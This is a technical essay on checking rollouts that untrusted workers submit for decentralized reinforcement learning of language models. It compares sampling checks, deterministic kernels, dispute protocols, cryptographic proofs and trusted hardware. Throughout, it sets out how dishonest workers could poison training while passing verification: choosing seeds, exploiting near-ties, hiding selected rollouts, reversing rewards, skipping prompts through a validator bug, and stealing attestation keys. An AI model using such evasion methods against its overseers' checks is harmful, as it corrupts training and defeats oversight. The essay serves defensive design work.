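Over many seeds, an honest worker would pick the first token 57% of the time, the second 35% and the third 8%. A test of probabilities would readily accept any of the three. But with this seed, an honest worker picks the second. It would pick the first only if drift had changed the difference between the first and second tokens' scores by at least 0.3, and the third only if drift had changed the difference between the second and third tokens' scores by at least 2.1.

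The validator computes its scores from the text the worker submitted. If drift causes an honest worker to pick a different token at position 50, the validator continues from that token, and the later comparisons remain valid. This avoids the main problem with regenerating a rollout, which is that one early difference changes everything after it.

The check needs no extra data from the worker, but both sides must use the same sampling procedure. Some software uses another method, which draws one random number between 0 and 1 and finds where it falls in the cumulative probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues give a separate score for that method. They recommend that providers agree on a standard sampler, which usually takes a few dozen lines of code.

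### How well Token-DiFR works

The validator and an honest worker usually agreed on more than 98% of tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, the rate was about 99.9% when both used the same hardware and software, 97% to 98% when they used different GPUs or split the model differently, and 95% when the worker used a different software library.

A high rate of agreement is weak evidence by itself. When a worker used the wrong seed, between 76% and 85% of its tokens still matched, because at most positions one token is so probable that the sampling noise doesn't change the choice. A 4-bit copy of the model with the right seed matched on 92% to 93%. The size of the disagreements matters as well as their number, and the validator has to average the scores over many tokens.

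The following results, measured by the strict AUC, are for Qwen3-30B-A3B with a mixture of GPU types:

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

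Karvonen and colleagues highlight that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an ordinary AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but by the strict measure detection takes about 1,000. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, needed only four tokens. Token-DiFR needs more text because a token on which the two sides agree gives it no information about the computation.

The small change in temperature went undetected even with 10,000 tokens, because the difference between A100 and H200 GPUs hid it. When the worker and validator had the same GPU type and set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Cross-entropy detected the change even on mixed hardware, so a validator that already has the probabilities should compute both scores.

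Token-DiFR was much harder to fool than cross-entropy. It still detected compressed models after Karvonen and colleagues tuned the temperature to disguise them. However, they tried no other deliberate evasion, and this one was aimed at the cross-entropy test. They did not test a worker that knows the Token-DiFR threshold and chooses its tokens to stay under it.

A shared seed should also expose a worker that adds a private instruction to the prompt, samples under it, and then computes the fingerprint without it. The instruction changes the scores, so some tokens will differ from those the validator gets with the same seed and the original prompt. Karvonen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They checked five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, where no seed is needed, and two stood out partly because they apparently used an older prompt format with a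 different system prompt. A subtler instruction would change fewer tokens, so detecting it might take much more text.

### Finding a few edited tokens

Averages are good at detecting a worker that runs the wrong model throughout, but they can miss poisoning, which may need only a handful of tokens. If a worker replaces five tokens in a 10,000-token rollout and each has a score of 5, the average rises by 0.0025, compared with about 0.04 for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

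Clipping, which means capping each score before averaging, makes this worse. Karvonen and colleagues clip because honest rollouts contain occasional extreme scores. They found that a cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores generally works well for detecting quantization. With Llama 3.1 8B, that percentile is only about 0.12 to 0.15, so a blatantly inserted token counts no more than a slightly unusual one. To detect poisoning, a trainer needs a second score with a much higher cap.

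Karvonen and colleagues tested something close to this by simulating a faulty sampler that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random between the two most likely candidates. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average of the verification scores failed to detect the fault. When they counted only scores above the 99.99th percentile, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. But the fault affected about 100 of those tokens, whereas a planted phrase might contain five.

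One large score does not prove that a worker cheated. With Llama 3.1 8B, about one honest token in 10,000 has a score of 1.8 or more, so submitting the third token in the example above would not be conclusive. An honest token can also get an infinite score before capping, because samplers often exclude unlikely tokens, and drift near the cutoff can make the validator exclude a token that the worker was allowed to pick. This happened to about one honest token in 2,000 with Llama, or five in a rollout of 10,000 tokens. A trainer can avoid this by turning the exclusion off.

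The position of the large scores is more informative. If roughly one honest token in 2,000 has a very large score, and such tokens occur independently, the chance of finding two among the first five tokens is about one in 400,000. An inserted phrase would produce several large scores in a row. A validator could therefore add up the scores in short windows as well as averaging them over the whole rollout. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this, and honest errors may cluster, so a trainer would have to measure the false alarm rate.

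The amount of text also affects what the validator can conclude. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. A single long reasoning rollout may be enough, but answers to grade-school problems are far shorter, so the validator has to combine many of them. The result then applies to the worker's whole batch, and a batch that passes may still contain a bad rollout.

### TOPLOC v2

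Prime Intellect also adopted seeded sampling after INTELLECT-2. Its *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling or a worker that ran arbitrary text through the model. TOPLOC v2 adds reproducible Gumbel noise, which lets the validator estimate the token originally chosen at every position in parallel, with a measurable margin of error. Prime Intellect says this method works across different GPUs, kernels and ways of splitting the model.

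SYNTHETIC-2 used the method on 1,253 GPUs. Prime Intellect reports a very low false rejection rate for the project, which it calculated by dividing the 37 penalties by four million rollouts. This calculation treats every penalty as a mistake, which would mean that the check caught no real cheats. Perhaps nobody cheated, or perhaps some workers cheated and passed.

In June 2025 and again in July, Prime Intellect promised a paper on the sampling proofs. Neither announcement includes the margin of error or any tests against dishonest workers, so the published evidence for Token-DiFR is much better.

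### Near-ties

Even with a shared seed, a worker can choose between tokens whose totals are almost equal. Honest machines disagree on 1% or 2% of tokens, and a validator must accept most of these disagreements. In a 10,000-token rollout, a worker can therefore pick the token it prefers at 100 to 200 positions, usually from only two or three candidates.

The worker can't use this freedom to insert a phrase of its own, because each choice has to be close to winning anyway. But each choice leads to a different continuation, so a worker could generate several from the same near-tie and keep the one it prefers, such as the longest that reaches the right answer. If one continuation in a hundred has the property it wants, it has to generate about a hundred, although they can share the text before the split. This takes much more compute than writing the text directly.

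Reducing drift reduces this freedom. INTELLECT-2's workers ran the model with the open-source software vLLM. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a common set of numerical rules for training and generating rollouts, which removes the mismatches they cover. If workers and validators both followed such rules, validators could accept far fewer near-ties, but every worker would need compatible software and hardware.

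### Who chooses the seed

A seed is useful only if the worker cannot choose it. INTELLECT-2's seed for selecting prompts depended partly on the worker's address. This stopped a worker from simply picking easy problems, but using the same formula to sample tokens would be risky, because a worker on a permissionless network may be able to create many addresses, calculate the seed for each and register only the one that gives the text it wants.

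A worker would need very little compute to find a seed that produces a particular opening. Suppose the model would begin an answer with a certain shortcut once in 10,000 attempts. The worker would need to try about 10,000 seeds but run the model only once, because the scores for those opening tokens are the same for every seed. For each seed, it just generates new noise and checks which tokens are selected. The resulting rollout would pass Token-DiFR perfectly, so this could bring back grail's edited openings, provided the model has a reasonable chance of writing the opening by itself. A phrase with a probability of one in a trillion would be out of reach for most workers.

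The trainer can prevent workers from searching over seeds by issuing the seeds itself after workers have registered and received their prompts. Each rollout in a group needs a different seed, since 16 rollouts with the same prompt and seed would be nearly identical. Tying each seed to a checkpoint, a prompt and a rollout number also stops a worker from swapping seeds between rollouts. A worker can still decline to submit a rollout after seeing it, and a sampling check cannot detect this.

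### Speculative decoding

Honest workers may want to generate text faster with *speculative decoding*, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together in one pass. In the standard version, the main model accepts some tokens and replaces the first it rejects, using a rule that preserves its probabilities exactly. Karvonen and colleagues give a typical speed-up of two to three times. The text is as good for training as any other, but the tokens will not match those from ordinary Gumbel-Max sampling with the same seed.

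A dishonest worker can loosen the acceptance rule and keep draft tokens that the main model would have rejected. This resembles the earlier trick of replacing only very improbable tokens. Templar Research acknowledges that grail's checks do not formally rule out such attacks.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to check standard speculative decoding. The worker records whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement, or the extra token that the main model adds when it accepts the whole draft. The validator then runs both the draft and main models over the text and calculates how likely each token was under the recorded route and seed. They did not test this method because their version of vLLM did not support speculative decoding. Because the worker supplies the record, a dishonest worker may be able to label each token with whichever route makes it look most plausible.

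The software has since changed. vLLM (2026) describes a system that decides at every step how many draft tokens to check, based on each token's estimated chance of acceptance. A validator cannot easily reconstruct those decisions, so it would have to rely even more on the worker's record.

A trainer could forbid speculative decoding, but this would slow some workers more than others. According to vLLM, the extra work adds almost no time when a GPU generates one text at a time, but at a batch size of 256 the draft tokens compete with real ones for computing power. Large operators would therefore lose relatively little speed, while someone running a single rollout on a home GPU might lose most of the speed-up.

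Another version of speculative decoding works with Token-DiFR without any record. The draft model can use the same seeded noise as the main model, and the worker can accept a proposed token only if the main model would have picked it with that noise. At the first difference, the worker uses the main model's choice. Apart from drift, the final text is the same as without the draft model, so the ordinary check applies. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this variant, and it would accept fewer proposals than a looser rule, but it lets honest workers save time without giving dishonest ones any new choices.

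## Exact recomputation, cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Fingerprints and sampling checks tolerate small differences between honest machines, so a dishonest worker can escape detection by keeping its changes within that tolerance. A trainer can remove the tolerance by making honest machines produce identical results. It can also demand a mathematical proof of each computation, or accept rollouts only from hardware that signs a record of the software it runs. These methods can give stronger guarantees, but most require far more computation or exclude many workers.

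### Making similar machines agree exactly

Batch size affects the order of addition. A kernel normally computes each long sum on one GPU core, but with a small batch it splits each sum among several cores to keep them all busy. A *batch-invariant* kernel adds in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a language model that involve long sums.

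Attention was the hardest, because its sums grow with the text and the GPU often has to split them to use all its cores. An ordinary kernel sets the number of pieces according to the current workload. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so that 1,000 earlier tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With the new kernels, the 1,000 repeated requests that had produced 80 different answers all produced the same answer. But an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds on the standard software. Thinking Machines had done little to optimize the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the same approach.

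The kernels also add numbers in the same order during prefill and decode. A validator with the same GPU and software could therefore run a finished rollout through the model in one prefill and should get exactly the worker's numbers. Thinking Machines got its generating and training software to match in this way in a reinforcement learning run, which stayed stable without the usual correction for differences between the two.

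If the trainer's recomputation matched a worker's results exactly, it would close several gaps in the statistical checks. Workers could submit an ordinary cryptographic hash of their hidden states, and even a checkpoint one step old would almost certainly produce a different hash. If the trainer also issued the sampling seed, workers would have no near-ties to exploit, and a single edited token would fail a rollout.

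The match holds only between machines with the same GPU model and software versions, and Thinking Machines did not cover models split across several GPUs. A trainer could keep a validator for each type of machine it accepts and reject the rest. The trainer should still be slow to punish a worker for failed checks, because an honest worker with a slightly different software version could fail every one.

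### Recomputing only the doubtful tokens

Changes in batch size rarely alter the chosen token, but they do so often enough to make exact comparison of long texts unreliable. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five models at temperature 0 and found that between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, with rates between 0.32% and 0.59% for the two Llama models. At a rate of 0.5%, the first difference appears after about 200 tokens on average.

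MarginGate generates text with the fast standard kernels and checks the gap between the two highest scores for each token. When the gap is small, it recomputes the token with deterministic kernels and, if the choice changes, corrects the token and its cache entry. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it recomputed 18.6% of tokens, and every output matched the reference. It added less than half the delay of LLM-42, an earlier system that recomputes every token.

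A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model needed recomputation for 49.5% of tokens, so the savings may be smaller for the long reasoning that rollouts often contain. Chu and colleagues tested only temperature 0. With random sampling, the system would presumably have to measure the gap after adding the seeded noise. The hidden states still differ slightly between runs, so a validator could require tokens to match exactly, but not hashes of the hidden states.

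### Fixing the order across different GPUs

Gensyn's RepOps library makes results identical on different types of GPU. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of many products. RepOps computes different entries in parallel, in any order, but always adds the products within an entry one at a time in a fixed order. It also uses its own versions of functions such as exponentials, because different GPUs may otherwise round them differently.

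Arun and colleagues measured how much longer models took to run with RepOps than with standard software at the same precision:

| Model | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% |

These figures leave out the overhead of using 32-bit numbers. The version of RepOps they describe works only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU, whereas language models usually run with 16-bit numbers. For a model the size of INTELLECT-2, 32-bit weights would take up at least 128 gigabytes, more than any GPU in the tests could hold, and generating each token would require reading twice as much data. RepOps therefore suits small models better than large ones, although the T4 result suggests that the overhead may be greatest on cheap GPUs.

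### How Verde settles a dispute

Once honest machines always produce the same result, a difference between two workers' results means at least one is wrong. Verde, the protocol that Arun and colleagues built on RepOps, identifies which one without repeating the whole computation. They describe it for disputes over training and say it extends directly to generating text.

Suppose workers A and B receive the same checkpoint, prompt and seed for a 10,000-token rollout. A is honest, while B switches to a compressed copy of the model after token 6,000. A dispute could then go as follows:

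1. Both workers send a hash of their final result to a referee. The hashes differ, so the referee asks each worker for hashes of its intermediate state after every 500 tokens.
2. The hashes agree up to token 6,000 and differ at token 6,500. The workers rerun that stretch and send hashes for every 25 tokens, then for every token within the first 25. The first difference is at token 6,001.
3. For that token, each worker sends a list of hashes, one for each operation in the model. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ, which is a matrix multiplication in the first layer.
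4. Both workers reveal their records of that operation, including hashes of its inputs and output. If B lists its compressed weights as an input, the referee asks for proof that they belong to the agreed checkpoint, and B cannot provide it.
5. If B lists the correct weights, its output is wrong. The referee obtains the inputs, performs that one multiplication and sees that A's output is correct.

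The workers' records could also disagree about which operation comes next. The referee resolves this by looking at the model's published structure.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computation required to run the model. The workers do more, since at least two of them have to generate every rollout. In total, the researchers estimate, the method takes less than ten times the computation of running the program once. In *Verde*, a blog post about the same work, Gensyn says it chose this approach because cryptographic proofs required too much computation, "at least for now".

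The protocol guarantees a correct result if at least one of the workers is honest. But if one dishonest operator controls both A and B, it can submit the same false result from each, and no dispute will begin. On a permissionless network, where one operator can pose as many workers, the trainer would need a reliable way to choose a second worker independent of the first, or would have to repeat some of the work itself.

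Verde is most useful when no trusted party can run the full model. INTELLECT-2's validators could run it, so they could have settled a disagreement by recomputing the rollout. RepOps would still have helped them by removing the need to tolerate numerical drift.

### Paying other workers to check

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that pays workers to check other workers' results and accepts small numerical differences. A scheduler randomly assigns one worker to generate the text and several others to verify it. For large models, each group of workers handles only some of the layers. Workers put down a deposit and can't tell from a request's format whether they are generating or verifying.

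The generating worker commits to its hidden states by publishing a *Merkle root*, a single hash from which it can later prove individual values. The verifiers run the finished text through the model in a prefill and commit to their own hidden states. After these commitments, a public source of randomness chooses the values to reveal. A program on a blockchain compares them, and a verifier whose values are too far from the generating worker's loses its deposit. A verifier that approves everything without doing the work therefore risks its deposit, because it does not know in advance which values it will have to reveal.

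The published protocol assumes that most verifiers are honest, but a small committee can still have a dishonest majority by chance. If 40% of verifiers are dishonest, about 35% of three-member committees will have at least two dishonest members. A rejected worker can therefore ask for another check by newly chosen verifiers. Wang and colleagues argue that one such appeal gives verifiers enough reason to vote honestly.

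They also claim that verification takes about 1% of the computation needed to generate the text. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, but verifiers have to process the answer too. By Karvonen and colleagues' figures for prefill, each verifier needs between a fifth and a third of the generating worker's GPU time, so three verifiers could use as much GPU time as the original job.

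Like other comparisons of hidden states, VeriLLM's would also need a sampling test such as Token-DiFR alongside it.

### What a cryptographic proof shows

A worker can also attach a cryptographic proof, a short file showing that a particular model produces a particular output from a particular input. The validator can check the file without running the model, and a worker has a negligible chance of forging a proof of a false result. A *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps the model's weights secret, which matters to a company selling access to a private model but not to a trainer that sends its weights to every worker.

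To produce the proof, the worker must convert the whole computation into equations and do extra cryptographic work on them. Multiplication and addition are easy to convert, but softmax, normalization and similar functions are harder (*NanoZK*, 2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more, while Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 times or more.

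The best-known measurements for a large model come from Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*. They used one A100 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a 2,048-token input:

| Step | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 986 seconds | Once per model |
| Producing a proof | 803 seconds | For each input |
| Checking the proof | 3.95 seconds | For each input |

Sun and colleagues' table gives 803 seconds as the prover's time, and a validator needs only about four seconds. Some later accounts report these times differently. Ong and colleagues, for example, give 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to validate it, then multiply both by 2,000 tokens to get 23 days of proving and 18 days of validation. Multiplying by the number of tokens also seems to overestimate the time, because one pass over a finished text gives the scores for all its tokens, so a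 rollout should not need a separate proof for each one.

Even the correct figures are too high for reinforcement learning. One INTELLECT-2 round has 4,096 rollouts, and proving that many at 2,048 tokens each would take about 900 GPU-hours. To finish within a 22-minute training step, the workers would need about 2,500 A100s for the proofs alone. Each new checkpoint would also need a new commitment. If commitment time grows in proportion to model size, committing to 32 billion parameters would take about 40 minutes on one A100, almost as long as two training steps.

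Full proofs were still slow in 2026. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds to prove a 16-token run of GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, on 32 CPU threads. Sun and colleagues used a GPU, so the results are not directly comparable, but this is still far slower than a trainer needs.

### Proving only part of the computation

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces proving time by having the worker prove only randomly chosen parts of a run. Its method, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, divides the model into chunks. The worker commits to the values that pass between all the chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. These always include the chunks that connect to the prompt and the answer. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, 22% of the time needed to prove all 47.

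Lim and Yong also ran a 70-billion-parameter model this way, but with room for only eight tokens. Proving 5 of its 163 chunks took 1,259 seconds. Running the model took about another 13 hours because their software does the required arithmetic very slowly.

The method is much better at detecting a substituted model than a small change. A worker that uses a different model throughout will get nearly every chunk wrong, so even a few random proofs should reveal it. To insert a phrase, however, a worker can run almost everything correctly and falsify one chunk near the end so that the last chunk outputs the chosen tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter run, the random sample had a 3 in 161 chance, or about 1.9%, of including any particular false chunk. The trainer would need 160 independent audits of the same kind of cheating to have a 95% chance of catching it.

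The trainer must also choose the chunks after the worker has made its commitments. Otherwise the worker can change a false value slightly, see which chunks would be sampled, and repeat until the sample misses every false chunk. In tests with GPT-2, each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds.

Other systems save even more time by giving up proof of exact correctness. Anchuri and colleagues have the worker commit to every internal value. The validator then checks a random path from the output back to the input, recomputing one value at each layer from those that feed into it. This reduces the worker's extra time from minutes to milliseconds. In tests, the method reliably detected models that behaved very differently from the original, and several attempts to forge the internal values failed. But Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that forgery is hard in general, and their formal guarantee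 does not cover a substitute that behaves almost like the original, such as a good compressed copy.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more compact commitment to the model's internal values and checks the layers that most affect the output. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the worker's time, and checking took 0.12% as long as running the model. The commitments prevent a worker from changing its values later, but Baser and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish where the values came from. The chance of detecting values that were false from the start depends on which ones the validator checks.

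*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the sampling to whole requests. A provider commits to its scores for every request, then proves, for a random few, how far those scores are from the ones a full-precision copy of the model would give. The system reduced throughput by about 1%. In the paper's example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test recognizes 1% of the bad answers, so 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detection.

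This reasoning assumes that the provider cheats to save money. Guo, Qu and colleagues exclude providers that cheat on fewer than 10% of requests or use extra computation to mislead the user, but someone trying to poison a model may do either. The main purpose of the cryptography is to hide a private model from the auditor. A trainer that already has the weights can measure the same distances with an ordinary prefill.

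### Why the proven model differs from the trained one

Most cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers, so the worker must convert the model's weights and internal values to fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, which removes numerical drift. But the proof then applies to the fixed-point model, while the trainer updates a floating-point one.

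The original and converted models can predict text almost equally well on average but still choose different words. In Sun and colleagues' tests, conversion raised the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only from 6.520 to 6.528. Lim and Yong compared the two versions of their 1.1-billion-parameter model at 334,705 positions in Wikipedia articles and found the same most probable token at about 85% of them. An earlier conversion had produced nonsense because it kept too few digits in one part of the model.

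A worker that generates a rollout with the ordinary model may therefore be unable to prove the rollout, because the fixed-point version would have produced different tokens. If the worker uses the fixed-point model instead, the proof will match, but the text will come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. GRPO may tolerate this, as it tolerates rollouts from a slightly old checkpoint, but nobody appears to have tested it. Speed is a more immediate obstacle. On a consumer GPU, Lim and Yong's fixed-point model took 26 seconds for a single pass over 512 tokens and ran out of memory at 1,024.

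### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that the machine's owner cannot read or change. In a process called *remote attestation*, the processor computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs a report containing the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The trainer can check this report to confirm that a genuine chip loaded the approved software, which can then sign each rollout it produces.

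If the approved software includes the sampler, attestation covers both the model and the choice of tokens. It could also cover the grading program and any tools the model uses, which the worker would otherwise control. The machine's owner can still select which rollouts reach the trainer by switching the machine off or withholding a signed rollout. To detect this, the software would have to number its rollouts and the trainer would have to check for gaps.

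Guo, Qu and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% from this protection on NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU. That is less than the measured slowdown from batch-invariant kernels or RepOps, and the validator has almost nothing to compute. But Guo, Qu and colleagues note that only specific NVIDIA GPUs support it. Requiring it would exclude the ordinary laptops in RL Swarm and the consumer GPUs in SYNTHETIC-2, so it suits a network of commercial data centers better than one of volunteers.

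The guarantee also depends on the chip's security. Wang and colleagues point to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as the timing of memory access. Physical attacks are a particular concern because the worker owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines, which would let a worker sign reports for software it never ran, and other secret keys from AMD machines. They also showed that an attacker could use stolen attestation keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection.

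### Choosing among the methods

Running batch-invariant kernels on a short list of approved machines looks like the most practical way for most trainers to check rollouts exactly. Trusted hardware is a reasonable addition when the workers are data centers with something to lose, but its signatures are weaker evidence when the hardware's owners are anonymous. Cryptographic proofs are still too slow for rollouts, and the faster partial proofs are weakest at detecting the small changes that poisoning requires.

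| Method | What it guarantees | Extra cost to the worker | Cost to the validator | Hardware | Ready within minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels with a shared seed | Exact model and tokens | About 60% more time before optimization | One prefill per checked rollout | Same GPU type and software on both sides | Yes |
| RepOps with Verde | Exact result if one worker is honest | 58% to 218% more time in tests, and a second worker repeats the job | One operation per dispute | One GPU that can hold the model in 32-bit form | For small models, unless there is a dispute |
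| VeriLLM | Hidden states match within a margin if most verifiers are honest | Commitments to hidden states | One prefill per verifier | GPUs for several verifiers | Probably |
| Full proof (zkLLM) | Exact fixed-point computation | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens with 13 billion parameters | About 4 seconds | GPU with at least 23 GB | No |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Correctness of the proved chunks | 1,259 seconds and a 13-hour run for 8 tokens with 70 billion parameters | 46 seconds | Server with 2 TB of memory | No |
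| TensorCommitments | A statistical chance of finding false values | About 1% | 0.12% of the time to run the model | No GPU for the validator | Probably |
| IMMACULATE | Detection of frequent cheating to save money | About 1% averaged over all requests | Checking proofs for a small sample | No special hardware | Yes, with proofs afterwards |
| Trusted hardware | Approved software ran, if the chip is secure | About 20% | Checking a signature | Specific data-center GPUs | Yes |

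## Controlling prompts, selection and rewards

Even if a validator could prove that the right model sampled every token, a worker would still have some control over the training data. It may be able to influence which problems the model answers and which answers reach the trainer. In INTELLECT-2, the worker also reported the rewards.

### Assigning prompts by seed

A worker that picks its own prompts can choose easy ones or reuse problems it has already solved. INTELLECT-2 removed this choice by drawing each worker's prompts from the dataset with a seed:

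seed = worker's address × step number + number of files already submitted for that step

The address is a long number that identifies the worker on the ledger. Validators have all three values, so they can repeat the draw and reject a file with answers to other prompts. Each submission raises the seed by 1, which produces new prompts. A worker can't skip unwanted prompts without submitting something, although it can wait for the next step.

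The worker also knows the three values, so it can calculate its prompts in advance. Jaghouar and colleagues report no abuse of this, and the attack described here is inferred from the formula. As with sampling seeds, a worker can try new addresses offline and register only one whose prompts for a future step suit it. If one prompt in 100 is suitable and each file covers one prompt, this takes about 100 tries. If each file covers four prompts and all four must be suitable, it takes about 100 million, which is still feasible because each try needs only a new key and a little arithmetic. The address is useful only for the step it was chosen for. With one prompt per file, finding an address that suits two steps takes 100 times as many tries.

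Easy prompts would save a worker some computation, since their answers tend to be shorter. An attacker would gain more, because searching over addresses would let it collect the prompts it needs even when the system assigns them. The false-arithmetic attack by Blagoev and colleagues, for example, needed questions that involve 2 + 2 or 2 × 2. An attacker could also look for hard problems, where a single correct answer has the largest advantage.

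INTELLECT-2 had some protection against this because Prime Intellect could block suspicious addresses. The company had also filtered the problems by difficulty, which left fewer very easy ones to find. In an earlier trial, rewards barely rose until the researchers kept only the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved between one and four times in eight attempts.

A better defense is to add a random value that nobody knows until registration has closed. Grail combines the hash of a recent block on Bittensor's blockchain with a value from drand, a public service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. An operator can then only compare the addresses it already has. If each address has a 1-in-100 chance of getting a particular prompt first, an operator with ten addresses has just under a 10% chance that at least one of them does, and an operator with 100 addresses has a 63%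 chance. Grail's payment formula also discourages operators from splitting their work among many identities.

But a worker on grail may not need extra addresses. *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap*, by the grail developer erfanMhi (2026), describes a bug in how validators matched prompts to groups. Validators numbered a worker's groups by their order in the file, so when an honest worker left one out, the later numbers were wrong and every prompt check on that worker failed. Validators now use the group number the worker wrote in the file, which fixes the bug but also lets a worker skip any prompt it chooses. The release notes mention a check that the number is an integer but no upper limit. If there is no limit elsewhere in the code, a worker could try thousands of group numbers and answer only selected prompts. A trainer can prevent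 this by capping the numbers and allowing only a few gaps.

### Submitting only some of the rollouts

Suppose a worker answers a prompt 16 times and gets 4 correct answers. Each correct rollout should have an advantage of 1.73. If the worker hides six of the failures, the trainer receives 10 answers, 4 of them correct. The mean reward is then 0.4, the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49, and each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.6/0.49 ≈ 1.22. The advantage of each remaining failure changes from −0.58 to −0.82.

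The trainer also underestimates the problem's difficulty, because it calculates a success rate of 40% instead of 25%. If the worker hides nine failures, the apparent rate is 4 out of 7, or 57%, and a trainer that drops problems above 50% would remove this one from its dataset. If the worker hides all 12, all the remaining rewards are equal and the trainer discards the group.

Hiding failures lowers the advantage of each correct answer. To raise the advantage of one particular correct answer, a worker can instead hide the other correct ones. If it hides three of the four successes, the remaining one is the only success among 13 answers and has an advantage of 3.46, twice what it would be if the worker reported every answer.

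Requiring 16 rollouts doesn't prevent this, because the worker can generate more than 16 and choose which to submit. For example, suppose that a model imports a certain library in half of its programs, and that half of its programs work, whether or not they import the library. In an average group of 16, four working programs and four failing ones import it. Their advantages are 1 and −1, so they cancel out and the model learns nothing about the library. If a worker generates 32 programs instead, on average 8 of them work and import the library, and another 8 fail and don't import it. If the worker submits those 16, the advantages of the programs with the library add up to 8, and the model learns that importing it leads to success, even though the model wrote every token and every reward is correct.

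Seeds can close most of this gap. The trainer issues a separate sampling seed for each of the 16 places in a group, and the validator uses it to reproduce the worker's choice of tokens, as in Token-DiFR. The worker can then produce only one text for each place, except where two tokens are nearly tied. If the trainer also rejects incomplete groups, the worker cannot hide a rollout without losing the other 15.

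Both rules are necessary. Without the seeds, the worker can replace an unwanted rollout with another attempt, and it can omit the rollout if it doesn't have to submit the complete group. Grail requires complete groups but apparently not seeds for individual rollouts. Its miner guide fixes the group size at 16, and the trainer publishes the temperature and other sampling settings with each checkpoint, but the guide doesn't mention a sampling seed for each rollout. INTELLECT-2 had seeds only for prompts.

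A worker can still withhold whole groups, but this selection is much weaker. In the library example, the total for an honest group varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 2. A worker that generates two groups and submits the better one gets an average total of about 1.1, whereas choosing individual rollouts gave a total of 8 for the same amount of computation. The best of ten groups averages about 3.

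An honest worker can fail to return some groups, because Grail's standard software drops a whole group if it fails to compute the fingerprint for any rollout in it, and because machines crash. But a trainer that knows which prompts it assigned can check which ones a worker didn't return. If the missing groups are mostly hard problems, or mostly about one subject, an innocent explanation is less likely.

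### Who computes the rewards

INTELLECT-2's validators checked only the range of the rewards, so a dishonest worker could have reversed them all. In a group of 16 answers with 4 correct, it would give 0 to the correct answers and 1 to the wrong ones. Each wrong answer would then have an advantage of 0.58 and each correct one −1.73, so training would make the model less likely to answer correctly.

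One benefit of running the tests on workers is that the trainer never has to execute programs written by a model. Jaghouar and colleagues isolated the programs from the rest of the worker's machine. They considered this enough for simple algorithmic problems but not for tasks that need access to files. Isolation protects the machine from the program but doesn't stop the machine's owner from changing the result.

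Regrading every rollout would probably have taken little computation. About 9% of INTELLECT-2's problems involved programming. If the workers drew evenly from the dataset, a round of 4,096 rollouts contained about 370 programs. Even at ten seconds of processor time each, testing them all would take about an hour on a single core, or a few minutes on a small server. The other problems were mathematical, and grading those only requires comparing the final answer with a known one.

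In grail, validators recompute the reward of each rollout they sample, which can require special hardware. According to one-covenant's *grail*, the project's repository page, in one task the model writes GPU kernels, and validators run them on a GPU to test whether their results are correct. Rewarding correctness makes sense here because a kernel's speed would depend on the validator's hardware.

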